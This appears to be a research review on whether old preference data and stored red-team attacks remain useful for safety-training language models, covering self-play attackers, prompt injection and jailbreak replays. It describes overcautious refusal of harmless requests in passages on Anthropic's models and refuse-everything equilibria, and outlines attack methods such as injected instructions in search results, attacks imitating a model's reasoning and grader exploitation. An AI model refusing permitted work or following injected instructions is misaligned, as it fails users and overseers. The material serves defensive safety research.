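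Longer delays cause trouble partly because small changes in a model's token probabilities multiply over a whole response. Suppose each token in a 500-token response has become 1% more likely since the model wrote it. The whole response is then $1.01^{500}$, or about 145, times as likely. If each token has become 1% less likely, the response has about 0.7% of its old probability. Importance sampling would give the first response about 22,000 times as much weight as the second.

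Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found this kind of imbalance in training on mathematics, reasoning and tool use. As responses became staler, a few of them dominated the updates and the effective sample size fell sharply. The paper's method takes smaller training steps when the effective sample size falls, and uses a correction that makes the updates less noisy. With this method, training remained stable on responses that were 128 steps old.

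Other methods limit the influence of individual tokens or responses, or select which old responses to reuse. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) describes one that masks the tokens with the most extreme weights and another that selects past outputs by recency and reward. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) tests its method on responses from a model that is refreshed every 64 updates. In *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026), a method that reuses old responses matches or outperforms GRPO on competition mathematics and programming. These newer results weaken the claim that reinforcement learning needs exactly current responses.

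These experiments do not show that training can use responses from a previous release. A delay of 128 updates may amount to hours or days of training, while two releases may differ in their base model, training data and safety policy. The number of updates is also only a rough measure of how much a model has changed, because one large update can change it more than many small ones.

None of the main comparisons needed new prompts. Tang and colleagues, like Lanchantin and colleagues, used fixed prompt datasets for both online and offline training, and the benefit came from generating new responses to those prompts. New responses may help less on old red-team prompts, because the current model often answers them safely already, while its answers to mathematics problems or requests for help can usually be improved.

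### Refreshing only some of the pairs

A developer may not need to generate new responses to every stored prompt. *Alignment Through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a small neural network to decide which pairs to refresh. The network calculates a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 from how strongly the current model favours the preferred response over the rejected one, compared with a fixed reference model. The weight is higher when the current model's preference matches the old pair's label.

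The method generates new responses to the prompt with probability $1-w$, and an existing reward model picks the best and worst. Training then uses both pairs, with the loss

$$w\,L_{\text{old}} + (1-w)\,L_{\text{new}}$$

where $L_{\text{old}}$ and $L_{\text{new}}$ are the losses on the stored and new pairs. If $w$ is 0.9, the method refreshes the prompt only one time in ten, and even then the old pair gets nine-tenths of the weight. If $w$ is 0.2, it refreshes the prompt four times in five and gives most of the weight to the new pair. The small network learns during training how to set these weights.

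This method did better on three tests of general helpfulness than the alternatives Yang and colleagues tried, including purely online training. It also needed 42% fewer new labels than online DPO. The result supports using old pairs selectively, but the selection rule could be risky for safety training. The current model may agree with a stored pair because it refuses that exact prompt, but still fail on a slightly different one. A developer using this method would need to attack the model with variations of the old prompts before deciding that those prompts no longer needed attention.

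### Keeping old comparisons for the reward model

In RLHF, the stored comparisons train only the reward model, so a developer has to decide separately how many earlier rounds to train it on. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied this choice over four rounds.

In each round, the latest language model generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public collection of general requests. A 7-billion-parameter reward model chose the better response in each pair, in place of a human labeller. Wolf and colleagues trained a much smaller reward model, with 70 or 160 million parameters, on these choices and then used it to train a 410-million-parameter language model. The 7-billion-parameter model also gave the final scores, so the experiment measured how well the small reward models had learned its preferences. Most results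 are averages over eight random seeds.

Wolf and colleagues trained each new reward model on one of three sets of comparisons: those from the newest round only, those from all rounds, or a sample from all rounds the same size as one round. Using all the rounds gave by far the best language models. Overoptimisation decreased from round to round as the reward models came closer to the simulated labeller, although some remained after the fourth round. For most methods, the gains became small after three rounds.

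Keeping all the data helped partly because there was more of it. By the fourth round, the combined dataset had four times as many comparisons as the newest round, so the equal-size sample gives a better indication of the value of age and variety. Using all the data worked much better than using this sample, even though both contained comparisons from every round. The number of comparisons therefore probably mattered a great deal. One version with the equal-size sample had the worst result of all, but it also continued training the latest language model, which may have been the cause.

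The experiment is therefore good evidence for keeping old comparisons alongside new ones, but much weaker evidence for using them in place of new ones. Storing old comparisons costs much less than labelling new ones, but training a reward model on every round takes longer as the collection grows. The experiment also used models that are very small by current standards and a labeller whose preferences stayed the same, whereas a safety policy can change.

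Wolf and colleagues also compared starting points for the language model. Restarting from the original supervised model in each round was reliable, but it limited how far the model could improve. Models that started from the previous round's model often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. A fault in an early reward model can therefore persist in the language model even after a later reward model penalises it. Anthropic avoided this in its weekly updates by restarting the language model each time, which meant repeating earlier training.

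### Harmlessness and needless refusals

Among these controlled comparisons of stored and new responses, only Tang and colleagues' includes a separate harmlessness task. Online training had a smaller advantage on that task than on summarising or helpfulness, possibly because a refusal can be correct for many harmful requests and even a stored pair can teach a model to refuse. Bai and colleagues observed that their models could probably score very well on red-team prompts just by saying they could not answer, which is easier to learn than giving useful help.

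Old data may do more damage than the small gap on harmlessness suggests. Tang and colleagues scored the responses with a preference model and used prompts from the training data, so they did not test new attacks. They also did not separately measure refusals of harmless requests, and two models can have similar harmlessness scores even if one refuses far more of these requests. In Sood and colleagues' prompt-injection experiment, DPO on stored responses did far worse than GRPO on new ones, although the difference in method may explain part of the gap.

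Anthropic's project shows how red-team comparisons can contribute to this problem. At an earlier stage, many of its models gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question. For example, they recommended therapy to a user who expressed slight displeasure. The models' harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the stored comparisons, while their helpfulness scores were still well within it. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained the models too much on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness.

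The red-team data made this worse because each conversation continued from the more harmful response. The reward model was therefore trained on many examples of conversations going wrong, but on few examples, after the first turn, of the thoughtful responses Bai and colleagues wanted, in which the model explains why a request is harmful or tries to dissuade the user. They partly corrected the problem by including more helpfulness prompts in training, and planned to have workers choose the best response in future.

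Fresh attacks collected under the same instructions would have had the same gap. A few comparisons between two safe responses could be more useful for fixing this than many new examples of unsafe responses. Researchers could still use the stored prompts to collect these comparisons, by having the current model write several responses to an old prompt and a labeller choose the most helpful safe one.

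Safety training also has fewer failures to learn from than most of the experiments on delay had. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped mathematics problems when the model's answers were all right or all wrong, and still had roughly half the problems in each batch left. On old red-team prompts, a much larger share of the groups may contain only safe responses. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* describes ARPO, a method that adds replayed responses to GRPO groups so that fewer groups have identical rewards.

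An invented example shows the limit of this approach for safety. A group has seven safe responses from the current model and one unsafe response from an old transcript. With rewards of 1 and 0, GRPO gives the unsafe response an advantage of about −2.65 and each safe response about 0.38, so the group now produces a gradient. But if the current model almost never writes the old response, importance sampling reduces the penalty on it to nearly zero. The seven safe responses all have the same advantage, and reinforcing everything the model already writes equally has almost no effect on average.

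Without importance sampling, the old response keeps its full penalty, but, as with DPO, much of the update may go into making an already rare response rarer. Experiments on mathematics cannot show how often penalizing the old response would also reduce similar failures that the current model still has.

### Why old pairs may suit a reward model better

A reward model can learn from an old comparison even when the current language model would write neither response. Suppose an old pair contains detailed instructions for making a weapon and a safe refusal. The current model no longer gives the instructions directly, but sometimes includes them in a fictional story. Training the language model on the old pair with DPO lowers the probability of the direct instructions. It also lowers the probability of the story only if the model represents the story and the direct instructions in similar ways.

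A reward model trained on the same pair may learn that the instructions are the harmful part. It can then give the story a low score, so that reinforcement learning lowers the probability of a response the current model writes. This also depends on generalisation, but the reward model only has to detect the harm in a response it is given, whereas a language model trained directly on the pair has to change how it writes in a situation the pair does not contain.

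Tang and colleagues found evidence for this difference. They measured how often each model agreed with the largest preference model about which of two responses was better. On the training pairs, the smaller preference models agreed about 70% to 90% of the time, whereas language models trained offline on the same pairs agreed at most about 70% of the time. The preference models were also more accurate on new pairs that a language model generated during online training.

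Tang and colleagues found almost no relationship between how well the offline models ranked stored pairs and how well they wrote responses. The online models wrote better responses, although they ranked the stored pairs correctly less than half the time. Offline training often improved the ranking by lowering the probability of both responses in a pair, but lowering the rejected one more, which leaves more probability for responses outside the data.

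Reward models can also work on responses from models other than those that produced their training data. Almost all of Anthropic's comparisons came from 52-billion-parameter models, but the reward models could still be used to train language models less than a fiftieth of that size. Some of these smaller models were unstable in training, probably because their responses were so different from the ones the reward models had learned from. Bai and colleagues also tested their reward models on a separate dataset of conversations with an AI system, and the reward models gave significantly lower scores to replies that people had marked as harmful.

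This generalisation has limits. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, the preference model became less accurate as online training moved the language model away from the stored pairs. Bai and colleagues' reward models scored a confident answer with subtle errors far above an honest admission of ignorance. Researchers had written both responses to mislead the reward models, so the example was probably unlike anything in the training data. During training, a language model could learn to produce responses that a reward model overrates in a similar way.

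Old comparisons also become less helpful as the current responses become harder to tell apart. Anthropic's final reward model correctly predicted workers' choices for 74% of new comparisons from the original model, 70% from the stage that selected the best responses, and 67% from the updated RLHF models. It had trained on all three kinds, so staleness alone does not explain the drop. Bai and colleagues attribute the drop to two good responses being harder to choose between. A reward model trained only on old comparisons would also have the fewest examples of such pairs.

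A developer can therefore use old comparisons to train a reward model on failures that are easy to recognise, and collect new labels for the responses it scores least reliably. These include high-scoring responses from the current model that people consider unsafe or needlessly unhelpful. The developer also has to check the reward model against people's choices as the language model changes, because the reward model's scores can keep rising after the responses have stopped improving.

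## Experiments on repeated rounds of automated red-teaming

New attacks can be much cheaper to collect than human preference labels, because one language model can write them and another can judge the results. A developer with an automated attacker can therefore attack every new checkpoint instead of relying on old transcripts. Several groups have made models safer by training them this way. Their results are harder to use as evidence about stale data, because new attacks usually differ from old ones in number, strength and variety as well as age.

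### Two early loops

MART, which Ge and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains an attacking model and a target model over repeated rounds. In each round, the attacker writes prompts and the target answers them. The attacker then trains on the prompts that produced unsafe answers, and the target trains on safe answers. After four rounds, the target's rate of unsafe answers to adversarial prompts had fallen by up to 84.7%.

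SEAS, which Diao and colleagues introduced in 2024, also updates both the attacker and the target after each round. When the original attacker wrote new prompts to test the final target, nearly all of them failed. An attacker that does not improve can thus produce fresh data with hardly any successful attacks.

In both loops, later rounds used a better-trained attacker as well as newer attacks, so the improvement from round to round does not isolate the effect of fresher attacks.

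### One model as attacker and defender

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues nearly eliminated the gap between rounds with a method called Self-RedTeam. One language model acts as both attacker and defender. The attacker takes a plain request from WildJailbreak and rewrites it, either hiding the purpose of a harmful request or making a harmless one look suspicious. The defender answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's private reasoning.

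One model plays both attacker and defender, and a separate classifier judges the result. The defender earns reward for safe answers, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, and the attacker earns reward when the defender gets any of these wrong. Reinforcement learning updates the model on both roles together, so the attacks always come from an almost current checkpoint.

For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained the same models only as defenders, on a fixed set of prompts. The results in the table come from the version of the paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Each cell gives the result with fixed prompts, then the result with self-play. The first three result columns show attack success rates, and the last shows the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered.

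| Model | WildJailbreak attacks | Shared jailbreaks | HarmBench attacks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 65.5% / 53.9% | 32.8% / 33.0% | 19.3% / 17.8% | 98.5% / 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.6% / 48.9% | 21.4% / 22.2% | 15.9% / 16.1% | 99.2% / 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.5% / 37.2% | 10.4% / 10.6% | 8.4% / 6.4% | 98.8% / 96.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% / 21.4% | 23.0% / 23.9% | 13.7% / 14.4% | 94.1% / 93.6% |
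| Llama 3.1 8B with refusals removed | 43.2% / 24.0% | 45.2% / 39.6% | 26.0% / 22.1% | 89.4% / 80.6% |

Self-play did better than fixed prompts against WildJailbreak attacks for every model, by 4.5 to 19.2 percentage points. For four of the five models, fixed prompts did slightly better against jailbreaks that users had shared online. Results on HarmBench's stored attacks were mixed. Self-play also made every model refuse more harmless requests, although the increase was small except in the last row.

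All the models in the table also trained on ordinary conversations. Without this extra training, self-play had a larger advantage for the Qwen models. For example, shared jailbreaks succeeded 4.0% of the time against the 14-billion-parameter model after self-play, compared with 12.2% after training on fixed prompts. But that model's score on AlpacaEval, the test of helpfulness, fell from 36.9% to 21.0%.

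These results are limited evidence against training on stored attacks, because the experiment mainly compares training with and without disguised requests. The fixed set seems to have contained only WildJailbreak's plain requests, while the self-play defender trained on rewritten, disguised ones, which the WildJailbreak test also uses. The self-play defender also had 50% more training samples. To test whether the freshness of attacks matters, a researcher could save the rewritten prompts from one self-play run and train another copy of the starting model on them.

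Liu and colleagues also tested the models with attacks that adapt to their target. Self-play reduced PAIR's success rate against the 14-billion-parameter model from 21.8% to 10.8%, and X-Teaming's from 76% to 66%. They compared self-play only with the original models in these tests, so the results do not show how well training on fixed prompts would have worked against these attacks.

Liu and colleagues also trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, and 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. It often proposed some version of a disinformation campaign, whatever request it started from. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks. An automated attacker therefore tends to repeat itself against a fixed model, as the human writers did in Wallace and colleagues' experiment.

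### What the equilibrium theorem guarantees

Liu and colleagues support self-play with a theorem about the equilibrium of the game. The attacker chooses a prompt $y_A$, the defender chooses a response $y_D$, and a judge assigns a reward $r$ between −1 and 1. The defender tries to maximise the expected reward and the attacker tries to minimise it:

$$\min_{\pi_A} \max_{\pi_D} \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(y_A, y_D)\right]$$

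Here $\pi_A$ and $\pi_D$ are the two players' strategies. The theorem assumes that an unsafe response always earns −1, that a safe response earns at least 0, and that the defender can always refuse, which is safe and earns 0. It concludes that at a Nash equilibrium the defender responds safely to every possible prompt.

Suppose that, at equilibrium, the defender gives an unsafe response to some prompt. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender's reward to −1. Since the attacker is already playing its best strategy, the defender's reward at equilibrium must be −1 too. But the defender could earn 0 by refusing everything, so it would gain by changing its strategy, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

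Liu and colleagues note that the theorem does not guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium. In the theorem, "safe" means safe according to the judge, so it does not rule out responses that the judge wrongly rates as safe. The training rewards also include extra terms, such as one for correct formatting, that are not part of the theorem's game.

The proof also treats the defender's response to each prompt as fixed, while a language model usually samples its responses. Suppose the defender gives a safe and useful answer to a prompt 80% of the time, for a reward of 0.5, and an unsafe answer the other 20%, for a reward of −1. Its average reward is $0.8 \times 0.5 - 0.2 \times 1 = 0.2$. If the attacker can already keep the defender's average reward at 0 with other prompts, it gains nothing by sending this one. The game can then be at equilibrium even though one in five responses to this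 prompt is unsafe.

*MAGIC* (2026), which trains a separate attacker and defender, uses a stricter condition called a subgame perfect equilibrium. The defender must give the best response to every prompt, including prompts the attacker would not choose. In the example, it would have to give the useful answer every time.

Liu and colleagues argue that holding either the attacker or the defender fixed prevents training from reaching equilibrium, so the guarantee no longer applies. This is a reason to keep generating attacks, but it does not show that stored attacks are useless. The theorem describes the end point of training, and a defender that is safe on every prompt is safe however old its training data are. Fictitious play, for instance, approaches an equilibrium by using all past attacks.

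### Objections to self-play

*The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) criticises the theorem and the use of one model for both roles. The group includes researchers from King's College London, Oxford and Sussex.

A defender that refuses everything can be at equilibrium. Suppose the attacker sends only prompts for which no answer earns more than a refusal. The defender earns 0 by refusing and cannot do better, and the attacker cannot reduce the reward below 0 because refusals always earn 0. Neither player can gain by changing strategy, so the game is at equilibrium even though the defender is useless. Another equilibrium has an ideal defender that gives the best safe answer to every prompt. Both defenders count as safe under the theorem, which does not predict which one training will produce.

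The reward used in Self-RedTeam penalises refusing harmless requests, and half of its starting requests are harmless. This makes the model less likely to refuse everything, but one variant still began refusing many more harmless requests. After Llama 3.1 8B trained without private reasoning, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded only 2.4% of the time, but the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests it answered fell from 98.4% to 52.8%.

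La Malfa and colleagues' other objection is that an attacker and defender with the same parameters cannot change independently. When the defender resists an attack, training makes the safe response more likely and the attack less likely. When the attack succeeds, training does the reverse. A small step of size $\eta$ that improves the defender changes the attacker's objective $J_A$ by about

$$\eta \, (\nabla J_A \cdot \nabla J_D)$$

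where $J_D$ is the defender's objective. La Malfa and colleagues argue that this link can lead the model towards consistency with itself, so that it writes attacks that put little pressure on its own defence. An attack can then be completely fresh and still teach the defender very little.

Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play freezes the original model and gives the attacker and defender their own small sets of additional parameters. Its attackers' success rate was about 10% higher than Self-RedTeam's attackers achieved against Self-RedTeam defenders of the same size, and about 15% higher against the original Qwen models. Both methods attack an up-to-date defender, so the difference comes from the attackers' strength, not the age of their attacks.

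*DACE* (2026) addresses another weakness, which is that a defender in self-play may forget earlier attacks. It measures forgetting between an earlier training step $t_0$ and a later step $t$ as

$$F(t_0,t) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in H_{t_0}}\left[\text{ASR}_t(x) - \text{ASR}_{t_0}(x)\right]$$

where $H_{t_0}$ is the set of earlier attacks and $\text{ASR}_t(x)$ is how often attack $x$ succeeds at step $t$. If these attacks succeeded 5% of the time at the earlier step and 12% at the later one, forgetting is 7 percentage points. To reduce it, *DACE* adds a pool of earlier attacks to the defender's training, and rewards the attacker for using varied strategies. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) also combines self-play with the replay of earlier experience. Both methods can generate as many new attacks as they need, but still keep old ones.

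### OpenAI's experiments with frozen and trained attackers

OpenAI used much more computing power for *GPT-Red*, and kept the attacker and defenders as separate models. Most of the work concerns prompt injection. For example, the attacker might plant an instruction in one of the search results while the defender is searching the web for a user. The attacker earns reward if the defender follows the instruction, and the defender earns reward for ignoring it and finishing the user's task.

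Before submitting an attack, the attacker can try drafts on the defender and see how it responds. To test the value of this access, OpenAI compared a frozen attacker that wrote each attempt independently with the same attacker using the defender's earlier responses to revise its attacks. Revision gave a higher success rate, especially when the attacker had many queries. Both conditions used the same number of queries, so the advantage came from adapting to the model under attack. However, the experiment did not measure the attacks' value as training data.

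OpenAI then compared three ways of training a defender, a smaller model in the GPT-5 series. One defender faced a frozen attacker, another faced a frozen attacker that could test and revise its attacks, and the third trained by self-play, against an attacker that was training alongside it. The attacks were direct prompt injections, in which a message is written to override higher-priority instructions. The self-play defender improved fastest and finished with the best resistance to attacks not used in training.

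This is good evidence that it helps to keep improving the attacker, but it does not compare old attacks with fresh ones. A frozen attacker can still write new prompts, and the one with access to the defender revised its prompts against the current checkpoint, so its attacks were fresh even though its skill did not improve. OpenAI did not include a defender trained on attacks saved from an earlier self-play run.

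During self-play, the attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to resist a strategy, and rose again when the attacker found another. Simple attempts to override instructions appeared early. Later attacks were more elaborate, and some imitated the defender's private reasoning. Attacks saved from such a run would therefore differ in kind and difficulty as well as age.

OpenAI also tested checkpoints of the attacker against checkpoints of the defender. Later attackers were almost always better against every defender, including the early ones, while early attackers did poorly against all of them. The attacker therefore showed little sign of losing old skills as it gained new ones. The result also suggests that old attacks may be weak because a less capable attacker wrote them, even if the defender has not changed.

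When only the attacker was trained, by contrast, it became better mainly at attacking the defender it had trained against and did worse against others. It was also more likely to settle on a few strategies, as Liu and colleagues had found.

Automated attackers can also exploit the grader, the program that judges the results. In one of OpenAI's examples, the instructions prohibited emojis and other symbols. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the grader counted the Chinese characters as a violation. OpenAI describes such ambiguous prompts as a common trick of its attackers. A stronger attacker may therefore add more false failures to a developer's archive.

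### Attacks that work on one model but not another

Early self-play runs with a single defender often produced an attacker that relied on a narrow set of strategies. OpenAI therefore added more defenders, including ones that resisted different types of attack. In one experiment, an early version of GPT-Red trained against nine frozen defenders. OpenAI then took the attacks that succeeded against each defender and tried them on the other eight. Many did not transfer well, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each defender's particular weaknesses.

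All these attacks came from the same training run, so neither their age nor a change of attacker explains the failures. The experiment shows that an attack's success can depend heavily on the model it was made for, so many attacks in an archive built against one version may target weaknesses that the next version never had. But these attackers could tailor every attack to its target, so their attacks may transfer less well than prompts that people write for general use. The experiment also did not test whether training on an attack that fails to transfer still helps.

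OpenAI started the final GPT-Red from GPT-5.5 and trained it against past models up to and including GPT-5.5. Its training used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI then collected attacks from this run and replayed them on other versions that GPT-Red had not trained against, including earlier models up to GPT-5.2. The attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models.

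In this replay, OpenAI tried recent attacks on older models, which reverses the usual stale-data problem, where a developer has old attacks and wants to correct a newer model. A strong attack developed against a more robust model may easily work on a less robust one, while the weaker attacks that beat the older model may fail on its successor. The nearly twofold difference therefore does not measure how often old attacks still succeed against newer models.

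It suggests that the older models already had weaknesses that GPT-Red later exploited. Transcripts may not include those weaknesses because the attackers available at the time were not good enough to find them. A developer could fill such gaps by running a new attacker on an old model, but running it on the current model would be more direct.

### Training GPT-5.6 on the new attacks

OpenAI added attacks from GPT-Red to the reinforcement learning for GPT-5.6. OpenAI had used attacks from less capable versions of the attacker since GPT-5.2. The paper names the models that GPT-Red trained against, but not the model it attacked to produce the data for GPT-5.6. The attacks were stale if that model was GPT-5.5 or older, and fresh if it was a checkpoint of GPT-5.6. The success of this training therefore does not show whether fresh attacks were necessary.

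In one part of the evaluation, OpenAI measured how often each attack in a set succeeded over several trials against a defender, then trained GPT-5.6 on the less successful half and tested it on the more successful half. It also held out from training some task datasets and all of agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs programs. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of attacks in each of these tests, with a high of 89%.

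This is encouraging for the reuse of old data, since attacks from earlier rounds are often weaker than current ones, and a model trained on weak attacks can evidently resist stronger ones. However, both halves came from GPT-Red, so they were probably more alike than attacks from different years would be. OpenAI also did not train a comparison model on the stronger half, which would have shown how much less useful the weaker attacks were for training.

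The largest improvement was against attacks that imitate the model's private reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of them and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. GPT-5.1 also had substantial training against prompt injection, but that training did not include attacks from a strong automated attacker and evidently did not prepare it for this type of attack. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from training on the new attacks, or whether the age of the attacks mattered.

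After correcting one grading error, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 also resisted every stored human attack from a 2025 prompt-injection competition. OpenAI then let GPT-Red write new attacks for the same kinds of scenario and test them on each model. Just under 4% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6, a lower rate than against any earlier model tested.

Testing with only the stored attacks would have made these scenarios look safe. Even a small failure rate matters when an attacker can try repeatedly. With an independent 4% chance of success on each attempt, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 17 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and some scenarios are easier to attack than others. The test also left out the other protections around OpenAI's products, so the rate for the deployed system should be lower.

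The difference between zero and nearly 4% does not measure the effect of the attacks' age, because GPT-Red was stronger than the human attackers in OpenAI's comparison on GPT-5.1 and could revise its attacks for the current model. A fairer test would have GPT-Red attack an older model in the same scenarios and then replay the successful attacks on GPT-5.6. Both sets of attacks would then come from the same attacker and differ mainly in the model they were made for.

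### A new set of attacks in every round

In ReSI, Zheng and colleagues rebuild the set of attacks whenever they accept a new checkpoint. They compared the results with two other methods. A3 automatically builds pairs of similar harmful and harmless requests and adjusts its training settings after each trial. *MAGIC* trains the defender against an attacker that keeps changing. The table gives the success rate of X-Teaming, which none of the three methods used in training:

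| Model | Before training | A3 | *MAGIC* | ReSI | Accepted ReSI rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 80.5% | 64.2% | 17.0% | 17.0% | 2 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 100% | 95.6% | 78.6% | 27.7% | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98.7% | 57.2% | 97.5% | 37.7% | 3 |
| Safin-1 | 64.8% | 58.5% | not tested | 43.4% | 1 |

ReSI reduced the average from 86.0% to 31.5%. For comparison, Zheng and colleagues tested four current commercial and open models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude Opus 5, and found rates between 56.7% and 84.9%.

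Continually updating the attacks does not explain these differences. *MAGIC* updates its attacks throughout training but barely changed DeepSeek's rate, while A3 reduced it by more than 40 percentage points. On Qwen, *MAGIC* did better than A3 and as well as ReSI. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the methods differ in their training data and settings, so the table mainly shows that the best method varies between models.

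ReSI's own rounds also usually changed the type of attack along with its age. For Qwen, the first round used successful plain requests and attacks from a program called DARWIN, and the second used attacks from another program, JailbreakSkill. Ministral moved from DARWIN to attacks from *MAGIC*. DeepSeek started with WildJailbreak prompts, then used JailbreakSkill, and finally used JailbreakSkill and DARWIN together. Safin had only one round, with prompts from WildJailbreak, and its X-Teaming rate still fell by 21 points.

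ReSI also replayed examples from earlier safety training in two of the four later rounds it accepted. Replay made up 484 of 1,088 examples (44%) in Ministral's second round and 1,680 of 8,400 (20%) in DeepSeek's third. The second rounds for Qwen and DeepSeek used none. Zheng and colleagues did not repeat these rounds with a different share of replay, so the final recipes do not show whether replay was necessary.

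The paper has no ablation that compares fresh attacks with old ones. The closest comparison is a set of short trials on Qwen that used data from three sources with the same training method and budget. Zheng and colleagues tested the trained models with H-CoT, an attack that interferes with a model's written reasoning. The attack succeeded on 16% of requests after training on JailbreakSkill data, and on 30% after training on data from either A3 or *MAGIC*. This is evidence that the source of the attacks matters, but the test has only 50 requests, so the difference is seven.

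When Zheng and colleagues expanded the JailbreakSkill training set from 1,022 examples to 4,092, the H-CoT attack success rate rose from 16% to 26%. The mix of examples and the length of training also changed, so the extra data may not have been the cause. The expanded training also made the model worse at following instructions, and it failed the acceptance check. Reinforcement learning from that checkpoint then reduced the H-CoT rate to 4% and restored enough instruction-following ability for the model to pass. Zheng and colleagues used the same H-CoT requests to choose between checkpoints and to report final results, so H-CoT is a less independent test than X-Teaming.

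Before this reinforcement learning, ReSI has the checkpoint write eight responses to each candidate prompt and keeps the prompt only if some responses earn the reward and others do not. This check ignores a prompt's age, so it can keep an old attack that still works sometimes, and it drops a new one that the previous training step has already fixed. Like *DAPO*'s filter, however, it will usually discard prompts on which the model rarely fails.

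## Measurements of old and new attacks on released systems

People outside a company who attack its released models rarely know what data the company trained them on. They can measure how often old and new attacks work on each version, but not how useful the old attacks would be for training. Even a clear change in the success rate has several possible explanations.

### Three causes of change

Attacks may work more or less often on a new version because the model changed, because the attackers changed, or because the developer trained the new version against the old attacks. If a new base model has weaknesses that its predecessor lacked, the developer's stored transcripts of old attacks may miss them. A new attack method may exploit a weakness that the old version also had, which the transcripts miss only because nobody had tried the method. If old attacks fail because the developer trained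 against them, the developer may still need the transcripts to keep the model resistant to those attacks.

Testing old and new attackers on both versions separates the effect of the model from that of the attackers. In an invented example, one attacking program dates from the release of version 1 and a stronger one from the release of version 2:

| | Success on version 1 | Success on version 2 |
|---|---|---|
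| Older attacker | 20% | 5% |
| Newer attacker | 45% | 20% |

Version 2 resists both attackers better than version 1 does, but the attackers improved enough to offset the gain. A developer who tested each version only with the attacker current at the time would record 20% both times and might conclude that nothing had changed.

It is harder to tell whether a model became more robust in general or learned to resist particular old attacks. One possible test compares published attacks with attacks of the same age and type that stayed private. If the published ones fail much more often, the developer probably trained against them. Another sign of such training is that the model refuses harmless questions when they appear inside old jailbreak prompts, as in the *Do Anything Now* tests of GPT-3.5. Only the developer can test this explanation directly, by training a copy of the new version without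 the old attacks.

### Replaying stored attacks on newer models

In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replayed the same 660 attacks on 12 Llama and GPT models released at different times. They created the attacks by applying 11 published methods to 60 harmful questions, using Llama-2-7B-Chat or GPT-4o-mini where a method needed a model to work with. They counted an attack as successful only if the response fully answered the original question. Success rates generally fell from older models to newer ones, most clearly within a model family.

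Huang and colleagues attribute the decline to better safety training. But the attacks used on the newer models were prepared with older ones, and the newer models' developers may have trained against the published methods. The replay cannot distinguish between these explanations because it included no attacks written for the newer models. Attack success rates were also low on some small models because those models could not follow the more complicated attacks, so the same stored prompts could work better on a more capable successor.

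The judge has to stay the same too. On 330 responses that were not outright refusals, eight existing methods of judging attacks agreed with human labels 29% to 81% of the time. Changing the judge could therefore affect the results more than changing the model. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) similarly warns about its own results. Attacks raised the rate of unsafe responses by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 19.8 points in the previous edition, but the models, prompts, attacks and judges had all changed.

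A 2025 competition produced a more detailed replay. It tested indirect prompt injection, in which an email, file or web page that an AI agent reads contains hidden instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes about 272,000 attempts by 464 participants on 13 models. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action without any sign of it in the agent's final message to the user. In total, 8,648 attempts succeeded, and success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

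Dziemian and colleagues then selected 2,679 successful attacks, with at most nine for each pair of model and scenario, and ran them on the same 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked 25% to 64% of the time on other weak models, but only 1% of them worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and none worked on Opus 4.5.

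If a new version is more robust than the one it replaces, the developer's old attacks may be like those that beat Qwen. OpenAI's replay of GPT-Red's attacks fits this pattern, since attacks from training against newer models worked more often on some older ones. However, Claude and Qwen come from different companies, and a model may share more weaknesses with its predecessor. Participants could also reuse attacks that had worked on another model, which may have increased transfer. The best old attacks to keep as a test are probably those that beat the developer's most robust earlier version.

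The stored attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. This comparison favours Gemini 3 Pro, because participants had written some of the attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none against Gemini 3 Pro. But at most 369 of the attacks (nine for each of 41 scenarios) were written against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all 369 worked again on that model and none worked on Gemini 3 Pro, the remaining attacks would still have worked about 36% of the time on the older model and 19% on the newer one.

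Gemini 3 Pro therefore resisted this set better, and the choice of attacks does not explain the whole difference. The replay doesn't show whether Google had trained it against similar attacks, or how it would have done against attacks written for it.

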